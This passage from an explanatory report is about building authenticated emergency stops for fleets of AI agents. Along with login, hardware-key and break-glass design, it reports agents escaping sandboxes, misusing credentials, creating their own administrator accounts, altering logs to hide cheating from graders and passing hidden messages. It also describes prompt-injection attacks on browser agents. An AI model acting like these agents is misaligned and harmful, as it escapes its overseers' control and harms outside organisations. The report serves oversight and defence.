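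- **Small enough to verify.** The order depends on a web application, a database, a queue and an orchestrator, all of which developers change regularly. Nobody could test that combination completely, and the result would be out of date within a week.

A small gateway outside the cluster would do much better. It would hold the only key to the payment system and check, for each request, whether the fleet has permission to run. An agent that had been ordered to stop might still be running, but it could not pay anyone. The gateway covers only what passes through it, so the company would need something similar for stock orders and outgoing email, and each addition would make the system harder to verify. Anderson's conditions also don't specify who may change the list. If the owner's login is weak, a thief could use it to give orders that even a perfect gateway would enforce.

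### An attack on a safety system

In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and moved from its office network through its industrial network to its safety controllers, the devices that shut the plant down in an emergency. There they installed malware known as Triton, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). American prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. They allege that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be running normally, which would combine a blocked stop with a false report.

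The plant was saved largely by luck, because the malware had bugs, and partly by safety controllers designed to put the plant into a safe state when they detect an anomaly. They did so, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack. The prosecutors count two automatic emergency shutdowns in all.

The plant's safety system was separate from its ordinary controls. This protects against faults such as a stuck valve, but it does little against attackers who can move between the two systems, and these attackers could reach the safety system over the network. Some controllers of this make accepted new code only after a person had turned a physical key on the device. The attackers found one with its key already in the "program" position, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*. The FBI now advises plants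 to put safety systems on isolated networks, audit the keys, and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

The charges are allegations, and the attackers were people with a government's resources. Triton is good evidence that a safety system becomes a target once an attacker can reach it, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI agent would seek out a safety system.

### Models that take access nobody gave them

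More direct evidence comes from tests of whether models use credentials outside their assigned limits. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

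Anthropic's Siren evaluation, published on 24 November, gave six models routine maintenance tasks in 26 weakened sandboxes and measured both how often they looked outside and how often they misused what they found. The four most recent models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. In a typical case of misuse, an agent read a login credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that its task allowed this. In the running example, that credential could be the dashboard's key to the queue.

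The fall from Mythos 5 to its successors is large, but the researchers do not know whether training or suspicion of being tested made the recent models more careful. In 43% to 67% of the Siren scenarios, the recent models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, more often than the two older models did.

Low rates also add up across a fleet. If agents met 100 such opportunities, each with an independent 3.1% chance of misuse, the chance of at least one misuse would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the sandboxes had holes that a careful company would close, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the rates do not estimate how often misuse happens in everyday use.

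The OpenAI incident that preceded the House bill involved real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It intended the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then used credentials that other people had exposed online to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their test tasks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before either company had connected the intrusion to OpenAI's test, attributed every stage of it to an autonomous agent system.

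OpenAI's account shows how long it took to stop the agents. On 27 June, before the breach, an alert led staff to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the package service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were using the service in a new way to pass each other messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. A company can revoke every credential it knows about and still lose control if an agent has what it needs to make more. For the same reason, the key that signs stop and restart orders should never be on a machine the agents can reach.

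OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. Six days later they shut down another version they had since identified, so the earlier confirmation was wrong, an error that did not require anyone to deceive them.

Some agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. It found little sign that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to their efforts to solve the test tasks, but an agent that makes itself an administrator to find an answer could still use that account to edit a permissions table.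 OpenAI recommends assuming that models may attack the controls around them, and using several independent controls.

### Asking the agent to stop

The remedies so far act on machines, keys and network connections. The alternative is to tell the agent to stop and rely on it to comply, as Summer Yue did when she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how often a written stop signal works. They imagined a website operator who can try to stop a stranger's agent from misusing the site only by putting text on the page.

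The researchers wrote 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses, and gave them to agents built on five models. The stop text was on the second page each agent opened. They compared four texts: a blunt command in the style of an injected instruction, a legal notice citing computer-crime statutes, a string of characters optimised to make a model refuse, and AutoGuard. They had chosen the AutoGuard text through an automated search for wording that led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate.

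Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the text, and counting those trials would make the text look weaker than it is. The main measure therefore leaves them out:

conditional halt rate = K / (1 − I)

K is the share of all trials in which the agent stops as soon as it encounters the text, before any harmful action, and I is the share in which it had already refused. If the agent refuses unprompted in 40 of 100 trials and stops at the text in another 30, the rate is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

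| Stop text | Mean conditional halt rate | Harmless tasks completed with the text present |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Blunt command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The last column comes from 250 harmless tasks run only on GPT-5.2. The rates behind the averages varied widely. AutoGuard stopped 98.1% of the agents in its best combination, while the mean across all four texts was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. The most important result for an emergency stop came from agents whose operator had told them in advance to ignore any stop signal on a page. For these agents, AutoGuard's conditional rate was 16.4% and the blunt command's was 7.7%.

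The tests behind these figures favoured the method in one respect, since every agent that had not already refused was certain to see the text. The figures also come from single runs, on web tasks only, with models that now have successors. And stopping an agent is harder for a website operator than for the agent's owner, who controls the machines. But the agent cannot tell who wrote a stop message, and better wording will not change that. Anyone who can write on a page can halt an agent that obeys stop messages in the text it reads, but if developers train the agent to ignore such text, as a defence against injected instructions, it will ignore legitimate stop messages too. Lee and colleagues call their texts a stopgap for a missing authenticated channel.

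### If models seldom resist

In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, but how often they do so varies greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions. Serious incidents outside the laboratory look rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search found four, all from security tests that one partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused a different model when it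 escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Rates depend heavily on the setting, however. In a British government test with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A company would have to work out which of these settings its own fleet most resembles, and reassess this with each new model.

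The case for independent authentication depends little on whether a model has its own motive to resist shutdown, because an intruder or an injected instruction can interfere without one. A perfectly obedient model will obey whoever controls its instructions, and the KILLBENCH agents ordered to ignore stop signals mostly ignored them. If an intruder controls the orchestrator, the stop message never reaches the model, so the model's character makes no difference. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that model behaviour is not a security control.

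This reply does not apply to the many intruders who want data or money and will not care whether the agents keep running. A thief who has copied the payment key can use it from elsewhere after the fleet has stopped, so the company must also cancel the key. An injected instruction can do only what the agent's permissions allow. If the agents only drafted replies for staff to send, a hostile instruction would have almost no way to interfere with the stop path. The example company has given its agents far broader permissions. Its cheapest improvement would be to remove their ability to edit the dashboard, the permissions table and the job that restarts them, which it could do before buying any separate equipment.

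## The owner's login: accounts, keys and sessions reserved for the stop

Even without those permissions, an agent may reach the stop button through the chief operating officer's open session, and her login fails whenever the company's identity provider does. An owner session should solve both problems, because only an owner can start one, it ends within minutes, and it permits only stopping or restarting the agents.

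### Why the everyday login is unsuitable

Identity providers fail often enough to matter. On 23 February 2026 Microsoft warned of errors in services that require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Asianet Newsable's *Is Microsoft Down?* quotes the company as saying that any user in an organisation with such a login might be affected. That morning an American university posted a notice, UNI's *Resolved* (2026), which lists its documentation site, where staff might keep emergency instructions, among the services with sign-in errors. outages.live's *Okta* (2026) reports that on 9 November some customers of Okta, a large identity provider, could not load its login page, and that the fault also affected other applications that use Okta for sign-in.

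An open session is a separate problem because a browser agent, which reads and clicks on web pages for its user, often works where the user is already signed in. Each site recognises the user by a cookie, a piece of text that the browser attaches to every request. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. A user asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The attacker has planted text on the page to convince the agent that an access review is holding up the work and that it should choose the default positive option on a linked screen. That screen is another service's request for the user to grant access. If the agent clicks "approve", the service treats the click as the user's consent. An attacker could use planted text in the same way to get an agent in the chief operating officer's browser to press "stop" or "restart".

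Telling the agent to leave the dashboard alone is a weak defence. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents built on six models, in 9,760 sessions, on tasks where the user asked them to keep something private. In 18.1% of sessions, the agents noted in their memory that they must not share the information, but they revealed it anyway in 56.7% of those sessions. The experiment was about privacy, so it is only indirect evidence about stop buttons.

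The session may be on a remote computer rather than her laptop. OpenAI offers a cloud browser that keeps working after the user's own machine is off. Notebookcheck points out that a login cookie stored there is enough to enter an account without the password or second factor.

Shortening the dashboard's session gives only limited protection. NIST's *Session Management* explains that a website and an identity provider keep separate sessions. When the dashboard's session expires, the browser goes back to the identity provider, which may still have the owner logged in and can issue a new proof without asking her to do anything. An agent in her browser could therefore renew an expired session by loading the page. Some newer sessions are tied to a secret held on one device, which prevents a thief from using a copied cookie elsewhere but doesn't prevent an agent on that device from using the session.

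Users can reduce the risk by keeping agents away from their logins. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises giving an agent its own browser profile with only the accounts it needs, and warns that an incognito window does not isolate anything if the login is still available in it. ChatGPT's agent mode can run logged out, without existing cookies, according to OpenAI notes quoted by Willison. But these measures fail if the owner forgets them once, so it is safer to put the stop on an account and a device that no agent uses.

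### How a hardware key works

FIDO2 is a set of standards for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and WebAuthn is the part that browsers and websites implement. The key can be stored on a small USB device. At registration, the device creates a private key, which never leaves the device, and a matching public key, which it sends to the website. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot use the public key to work out the private one.

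Logging in then takes five steps:

1. The website sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and passes both to the device.
3. The owner enters a PIN and touches the device.
4. The device signs the result.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are correct.

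In simplified form,

signature = Sign(private key; site, flags, H(challenge, address))

H is a hash function, which reduces any data to a short fingerprint, and the flags record whether the owner touched the device and entered the PIN. A fake login page has the wrong address, so a signature obtained there is useless on the real site. A recording of an old login also fails, because it contains an old challenge. NIST does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because a fake site can immediately pass them on to the real one. Requiring a touch makes it harder for malware to use the key without the owner's knowledge, though she might still touch it at the wrong moment.

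NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets three grades of login. The highest requires a private key that cannot leave its hardware, resistance to phishing and a deliberate act by the user at every login. It rules out passkeys that sync between devices, because syncing requires copying the private key. The chief operating officer should avoid them too, since syncing might copy the key to the laptop where she runs agents.

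Key-only login also prevents an attacker from locking the owner out through repeated failed logins. For passwords and other secrets that an attacker could guess, NIST tells services to disable the login after at most 100 consecutive failures, and acknowledges that attackers can use such limits to lock out the real user. An agent that knew the chief operating officer's username could lock her out this way before she needed the stop. Nobody can guess a signature, so a service that accepts only hardware keys doesn't need that limit. The PIN allows no more than ten wrong tries, but an attacker would need access to the device to use them up.

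### An owner session from enrolment to record

**Enrolling the owner.** Someone who knows the chief operating officer should register her keys in person, and the list of public keys should be stored outside the runtime. NIST requires a strong login before anyone adds a key to an account, and a notice to the account holder by a separate route. Without these checks, a thief with a weaker login could add his own key. A company must also enroll the owner before an emergency. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends creating emergency accounts and permissions in advance, because the systems that create them may be down when they are needed.

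**Storing the key.** Microsoft recommends fireproof safes in separate locations, and Google Cloud prefers physical storage to a software password manager. This suits administrators regaining control of a locked account, but it may be too slow for a stop. The runaway refunds cost $2,000 a minute, so a 25-minute drive to a safe would cost $50,000. The owner should carry one key and keep a spare in a safe. Anyone who steals the key she carries still needs the PIN.

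Microsoft tells holders of emergency accounts to use a designated secure computer. Agents give owners another reason to use one, because some browsers with built-in agents can read masked input such as passwords, as University of Washington researchers report in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. An agent on an owner's everyday laptop could also start a login just when she expected to touch the key for something else. A clean device, with no agents, email or ordinary browsing on it, avoids both problems. The device also needs its own internet connection. *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, AWS's design for reaching a cluster when the company's login is down, calls the network route the prerequisite that teams most often miss. Even an administrator with full rights can't reach a cluster on a private network from outside that network.

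**Confirming the exact order.** A login proves that the owner is there, but not what she wants done. If someone had altered the page, she might touch the key to stop the agents while the page sent an order to restart them. The stop service can reduce this risk by building the challenge from the order itself:

challenge = H(order, random number)

The order might read "stop all agents, 14:32, 5 December". The signature is valid only for those words, and any component that later receives the order can check it without trusting the service that passed it on. European payment rules similarly tie a customer's approval to one amount and one payee. But most hardware keys have no screen, so the owner still relies on her device to display the order correctly, unless a second device shows it to her independently.

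**Ending the session.** At NIST's highest grade, a session may last 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes without activity. Those limits suit someone who works in an application all day. The AWS cluster design is stricter, requiring a full login within the past hour to open a session. Sessions last an hour by default, but operators can request ones as short as 15 minutes. Someone who logged in 59 minutes ago can therefore open a one-hour session and still give orders almost two hours after logging in.

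An emergency stop doesn't need a continuing session. Each login can authorize one stop order and expire after two minutes if the owner doesn't use it. NIST warns that asking people to log in too often encourages workarounds, but an owner who stops the agents only a few times a year has little reason to look for them.

A short session doesn't help if someone can use a permanent credential instead. Many services issue API keys, which let a script send commands without a person present, and any agent that finds a key can use it. In the AWS design, operators work from a command line, where people commonly keep such a key in a file. The key alone would not open the emergency role, since the operator must also type a fresh code, but an owner's stop doesn't need a stored key. AWS also advises against giving the role to automation, which it says would create "a standing administrative credential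 with a misleading name".

**Recording the order.** The record should show who ordered the stop, with which key, when, and what happened next. AWS makes operators attach their own username to the session so that no one can act in a colleague's name. It also alerts the on-call staff whenever anyone uses the role. The records should be kept in storage that neither the agents nor the owners can edit. If that storage is down, the stop should go ahead anyway, because waiting for it would add another way for the stop to fail. The device should keep a copy of the record to send later.

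### What the cloud providers recommend

Cloud providers already advise customers to keep emergency logins that let administrators back in when the normal login fails. They call these "break-glass" accounts, after the glass over a fire alarm. AWS's *Break glass access* includes among their uses failures and security incidents at the identity provider, and disasters in which a company loses its entire cloud or identity team. The three largest providers make similar main recommendations.

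| | Microsoft (Entra ID) | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | At least two | Two to five | As few as possible, with one person each, or one shared root user |
| Login method | FIDO2 passkey or certificate, different from administrators' usual method | Strong password and a FIDO security key, with at least two keys per account | Strong password and a second factor |
| Exclusions from normal policy | Any access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in | The company's single sign-on; at least one account is also exempt from access rules based on location or device | The company's identity provider |
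| Alerts | Every sign-in | Successful and failed logins and password changes, in an hourly check | Activity in the emergency account, especially outside a recorded emergency |
| Tests | At least every 90 days, and after staff changes | No set interval for these accounts | "Periodically"; quarterly in the cluster design |

The providers disagree about whether an account should belong to one person. Microsoft and Google Cloud normally recommend emergency accounts that belong to no individual, so that they remain usable when staff leave, though Microsoft also accepts individual accounts because they make people accountable. AWS favours individual accounts because the logs then show who signed in. Individual accounts are better for an AI stop because the company has to know which owner gave an order, and a second owner can keep the stop available if the first leaves.

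Microsoft also wants the emergency account's administrator role to be permanently active. Other administrators may have to activate their role through a separate service, sometimes with a colleague's approval. If every administrator needs approval and none is active to give it, nobody can activate the role. The activation service can also fail. In December 2025, customers' requests to it failed after a configuration change, according to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025).

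All these accounts still depend on the provider's own identity service. Microsoft's are "cloud-only", so they work without the company's own login servers, but they cannot sign in if Entra ID, which hosts them, fails. Microsoft runs a backup login system on separate infrastructure. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that it keeps existing sessions from the previous three days working during an outage, so it would probably not help an emergency account last used in a quarterly test. Google's emergency accounts are part of its Cloud Identity service. In AWS's cluster design, every step of the login happens inside AWS. AWS acknowledges that a different arrangement, for failures of its staff-login service, needs both its core permissions system and the customer's own identity provider to be working.

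Relying on a cloud provider to check logins is acceptable for most repairs, because an administrator needs the cloud to be working anyway. It is a bigger problem for an emergency stop, because servers can keep running while customers cannot log in, as in the AWS outage of October 2025. A company whose agents run on one provider's machines therefore has good reason to check its owners' logins outside that provider.

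### When the key or the owner fails

NIST recommends that each person have at least two separate means of login, and it tells services to cancel a lost one promptly because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. That reasoning is less convincing for an emergency stop, because an attacker could report the owner's key lost just before an attack. A false report cannot lock the owner out if she has two keys and the company cancels only the one reported lost. The spare has to be ready to use from the start, because replacing a key can take days and should happen after the emergency.

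Owners also sleep, travel and switch off their phones. If each of the two owners has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, independently of the other, at least one will answer 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). A third owner would raise this to 99.2% but add another login to protect. Two owners on the same flight could both be unreachable, a common-cause failure, so they should check each other's travel plans. A company can also temporarily give on-call staff a limited right to stop the agents.

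When an owner leaves the company, someone must remove her keys that day. Google's emergency accounts are exempt from the routine that closes departing employees' accounts, and a stop account outside the company's usual login will probably not be covered by that routine either. Microsoft advises changing safe combinations and testing the accounts again after a departure.

A key and PIN can't show that an owner is acting freely. If someone forces the chief operating officer to stop the agents, an immediate alert to her deputy will at least reveal that something is wrong. She could also register an extra key that stops the agents as usual but silently calls for help, like the duress codes on burglar alarms. If someone forces her not to stop the agents, her deputy can still stop them alone.

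A malicious owner could halt the agents repeatedly or, worse, remove the deputy's keys before letting the agents do damage. AWS recommends that peers or managers approve emergency access where appropriate, but requiring approval before a stop would let any approver block it while losses mounted. Approval makes more sense for restarting the agents and changing the list of keys, and a review after each stop can deal with misuse. AWS also recommends a policy, set above the individual accounts, that prevents anyone from altering or deleting the emergency roles. The example company could similarly require its chief executive to approve any change to the owners' keys, so that neither owner could lock the other out by acting first.

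The most serious objection to emergency accounts is that they can become the easiest way in for an attacker. The accounts in the table have almost unlimited rights and are exempt from many of the usual checks, so a thief would prefer one to an ordinary administrator's login. Alerts and hardware keys help, but cutting the account's rights helps more. Microsoft and Google grant full administrator rights because nobody can predict what an administrator will have to repair. A stop account needs permission to issue only one or two commands. A thief with access to it might halt the agents, but could not read customer records or create new administrators. The company would keep a separate break-glass account for repairs.

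Emergency accounts can also fail through neglect. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that companies may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired, the account is disabled or the alerts don't work. It recommends replacing credentials every 90 days. Google advises against automating this for passwords, because the script would need the highest rights and would attract attackers. With two owners and no passwords, the company can replace the credentials by hand.

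### The new owner login in the running example

The example company first removes the fleet-wide stop button from the dashboard, so that an agent with an open dashboard session can't use it. It puts a new stop page on a small service at a different cloud provider, with a separate web address and DNS provider. The service accepts only four hardware keys, two for the chief operating officer and two for her deputy. Each owner carries one key, and the spares are kept in safes in two different buildings. No password, help desk or everyday login can open the page.

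Each owner also gets a cheap tablet used only for the stop page, with a mobile connection from a different carrier. When the refunds go wrong, the chief operating officer opens the stop page, chooses "stop all agents", enters her PIN and touches her key. The service checks that the signature matches that exact order, accepts the order only once, and ends the session. This should take less than a minute. Her deputy and the head of security immediately get a text message, and the record goes to storage that neither owner can edit.

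Every three months the owners stop a test fleet this way. The operations team then tries to stop it with an everyday login, a browser agent's open session, a signature from an earlier order, and a key that is no longer on the list, all of which should fail. AWS's cluster design makes the same kind of test mandatory, because teams that skip it may discover months later that the second factor was never required. The team also checks that the stop page's security certificate won't expire before the next test, since the job that renews the other certificates runs on the cluster and must not have access to this one.

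## Separate channels for confirming and sending the order

The tablet and hardware key give the chief operating officer one good route to the stop page. If the tablet's mobile carrier has an outage or the service behind the page is down, she can't use the page even with valid credentials. She needs a second channel, which could be anything from another app on her phone to a manual power switch.

### Seven channels, from least to most independent

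| Channel | What it shares with the runtime | How the owner proves who she is | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second app on the same phone | The identity provider | Unlocks the phone and opens the app | One lost, dead or infected phone disables both apps |
| Text message or voice call | The identity provider, which sends the code | Receives a code at her number | No signal, or a thief takes over the number |
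| Push confirmation on a separate device | The identity provider | Responds in an app registered to her | No data connection, or she approves a thief's request |
| Management network with its own login | The building, its power and often its cables | Uses an account that exists only on that network | A shared fault, or a flaw in the management hardware |
| Mobile-network console | The building and its power | Uses an account stored on the console | Weak signal, a lapsed SIM contract or a forgotten password |
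| Call to on-site staff | The building | Answers a callback and gives a one-time code | Nobody picks up, or staff believe an impostor |
| Physical switch or power cut | Nothing that an agent can reach | Has a key to the room | She is too far away, or backup power keeps the machines on |

The first three channels only confirm the owner's identity. Her order then takes its usual route, so a company that bought all three would still have only one way to stop the agents. The other four channels can carry the order itself.

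The order of the middle rows is debatable. A text message can arrive when a phone has no data connection, so it will work in some outages when a push prompt doesn't. Push still ranks higher because nobody can redirect it by deceiving a phone company. A management network can also be only partly separate from the main one. Facebook's out-of-band network, for example, went down with its main network.

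A mobile-network console is a small box in the server rack with its own SIM card. An administrator can connect to it over the mobile network to type commands to the machines beside it or switch off their power. The console would have helped Rogers only if its SIM had come from a competitor.

An attempt to cut the power can fail because many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, and most data centres have batteries and generators that start automatically. Someone has to work out in advance which switches to throw. The example company has a bigger problem because it rents its cluster. It can't install a console in the cloud provider's building or ask the staff there to unplug a machine that other customers may be using.

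### NIST's rules for a second device

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give detailed rules for the first three rows of the table. A second channel must connect the login service to a physical device that the user controls. Both channels may end on the same phone, as long as the phone doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. The second channel must be encrypted unless it uses the public telephone network.

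Under NIST's rules, a browser and a confirmation app on the same phone can count as separate channels. This helps against an eavesdropper on one channel, but a flat battery would disable both. NIST's test concerns whether information leaks between channels, and an emergency stop also needs channels that don't fail together.

A short random code links the two channels. The service can send the code to the user's phone for her to type into the login page, or the login page can display it for her to type or scan into the phone. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Requesting a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts, because that would give an attacker more guesses. An attacker who gets 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

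NIST bars email for this purpose because a thief may need only a password to read it and can also intercept or reroute it. It also bars asking the user to compare codes on two screens and tap "approve" if they match, since people tend to approve without comparing. That ban is new in this edition, according to NIST's *Change Log*. NIST doesn't allow the user to pick the right code from a short list either, because she might guess it. The example company's everyday login, in which the chief operating officer only confirms a prompt on her phone, would not meet the rules.

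NIST still allows text messages and voice calls but classes them as "restricted", the only login method with that status. An organisation that uses them must assess and accept the risk, warn its users, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. It should also check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before it sends a code. For a stop order, that check could wrongly flag an owner as a thief because she replaced her phone that morning.

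### Repeated prompts and stolen phone numbers

In a repeated-prompt attack, also called push bombing or prompt bombing, an attacker who has the victim's password keeps trying to log in. Each attempt sends a prompt to the victim's phone, and the attacker hopes the victim will eventually approve one. An intruder got into Uber this way in September 2022, after a contractor rejected several prompts and then approved one.

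Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 push attacks from June 2023 to May 2024, of which users accepted 5%. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 20 managers would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰), if each manager decided independently. Accepted fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of a quarter of the security incidents that Talos' response team handled in the first quarter of 2024. According to the security company DomainTools, prompt bombing featured in 14% of the social engineering incidents (those in which attackers manipulate people) in Verizon's 2025 breach report.

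Most of the people who approved an attacker's prompt had received between one and five prompts, and very few had received 20 or more. Limiting the number of prompts, as NIST advises, would therefore prevent only a small share of these approvals. Attackers in the United States favoured the hour from 8 to 9 a.m., when staff were logging in anyway and a prompt looked routine. Requiring the user to type a number from the login screen into the app works better, because a victim who isn't logging in has no number to type. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends this method, which is one of the two that NIST permits. An attacker could still phone the victim and read out the number.

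Phones may also make people easier to deceive. In simulated attacks, phone-based lures had a median click rate of 2%, against 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The "up 40%" figure for mobile social engineering success in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) refers to this difference, not to a rise over time.

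SIM swapping is the main threat to codes sent by text or voice call. The attacker persuades or bribes a phone company's staff to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. In January 2024, a man with a forged identity card obtained the number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X. His accomplices used the number to reset the account's password and announce an approval the commission had not yet given.

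The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 971 complaints of SIM swapping, with losses of $17.4 million, or about $17,900 each. In 2021 the bureau received 1,611 complaints, with losses of more than $68 million. These numbers are small among a million complaints a year, and they include only reported cases. But SIM swappers choose their victims, and the owner of a large fleet of agents is an obvious target. The thief would receive her codes, and her own phone would lose service. If someone swapped the SIM in the stop tablet, the tablet would lose its mobile connection, but the thief still couldn't sign an order without her hardware key.

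Attackers can also take over the second channel through the staff who administer it. Cisco Talos describes intruders who persuaded an IT department to register the intruders' device, changed a contractor's phone number, or used administrator rights to switch off the second factor. NIST treats changing a phone number as adding a new login method and requires the same checks for both.

### Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication

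Developers increasingly use a second channel to ask people to approve what agents do. A common standard for this is *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA). Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) designed it for cases such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity through the customer's phone. Auth0, which sells login services, applies CIBA to agents in its guide *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*.

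Suppose an agent in the running example wants to make a $7,200 payment, which needs the finance manager's approval:

1. The agent's software, which the standard calls the client, sends a request to the login provider. It proves its own identity, names the finance manager and specifies the access it wants.
2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a reference number with an expiry time, for example two minutes.
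3. The provider contacts the finance manager's phone. He logs in there and approves or refuses.
4. The client collects the result by asking the provider at intervals or waiting for a notification. If he approved, it includes an access token, a credential that the payment system will accept.
5. The agent makes the payment. If he refused or didn't answer in time, there is no token and no payment.

This suits approvals well because the agent can do other work while it waits, and no money moves if the finance manager is asleep.

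A stop has the opposite default, since the agents keep running if nobody acts. The owner also has to initiate a stop, but in CIBA the client initiates the exchange, and the standard has no message that lets a person interrupt a client that hasn't asked for anything. If a hijacked agent never sends a request, she has nothing to refuse. Even if it does, her refusal blocks only that payment, and the rest of the fleet keeps running.

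The client also supplies the "binding message", a short text that the user can compare on two screens to check that both belong to the same transaction. In Auth0's sample code, this text is the question that the user sees on the phone, so a hijacked agent could request one thing and describe another unless the provider also displays details that it has checked itself. NIST no longer trusts this kind of comparison, although a provider could add a typed code or a hardware key because CIBA doesn't specify the login method. When an agent works unattended, there may be no second screen to compare.

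To prevent unwanted prompts, CIBA can require the person to give the client a secret "user code" before it sends a request. Fernandez and colleagues forbid clients to store the code, so an agent working overnight would have to wake the finance manager to get it before prompting him. Companies will therefore be tempted to leave this optional defence off for agents.

Newer proposals also begin with the agent proposing an action. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains CIBA, published a draft that extends the pattern to other conditions an agent may have to meet before it acts, and lets an automated system, rather than a person, satisfy them. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed *CHEQ*, a protocol for confirming agents' decisions, but their draft expired in April 2026.

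A company could reverse the roles by making the stop page the client. The owner would open the page, which would send a CIBA request to her phone. That removes the main defect, but it makes stopping the AI depend on the login provider again, even though her hardware key already proves her identity without it.

### Orders by voice

A phone call needs no app, browser or password, and the person who answers can still act when every screen in the company is blank. But that person has to decide whether the caller is the owner, and recognising her voice is no longer good evidence. Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime* lists voice cloning among the methods the FBI says scammers now use. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, though these figures cover every kind of AI-assisted crime.

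Software is no better at verifying a voice. NIST forbids login systems to identify people by voice, though it allows fingerprints and faces under certain conditions. Video can be faked too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues on screen were fakes.

Two older precautions still work. The first is to hang up and call back on a number from a printed list, which defeats a caller who has faked their caller ID. The second is a secret that the two sides agreed on in person. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from a convincing imitation of the chief executive's voice, and exposed the caller by asking which book the chief executive had recently recommended. But an agent or intruder with access to the company's email might have known the answer.

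A fixed code word is only slightly better, because anyone who overhears it once can use it again. Many companies also let software record and transcribe their calls, which could put the word into a file that agents can read. Printed one-time codes avoid this. NIST's rules for such lists require random codes of at least six digits, each valid for only one successful use. With a printed card, a voice order could go like this:

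1. The owner calls the person on duty, gives her name and says that she is ordering a stop.
2. The person on duty hangs up and calls the number on the printed list.
3. He reads out a position on the card, such as row C, column 4, and she answers with the code printed there.
4. He repeats the order, she confirms it, and he carries it out.
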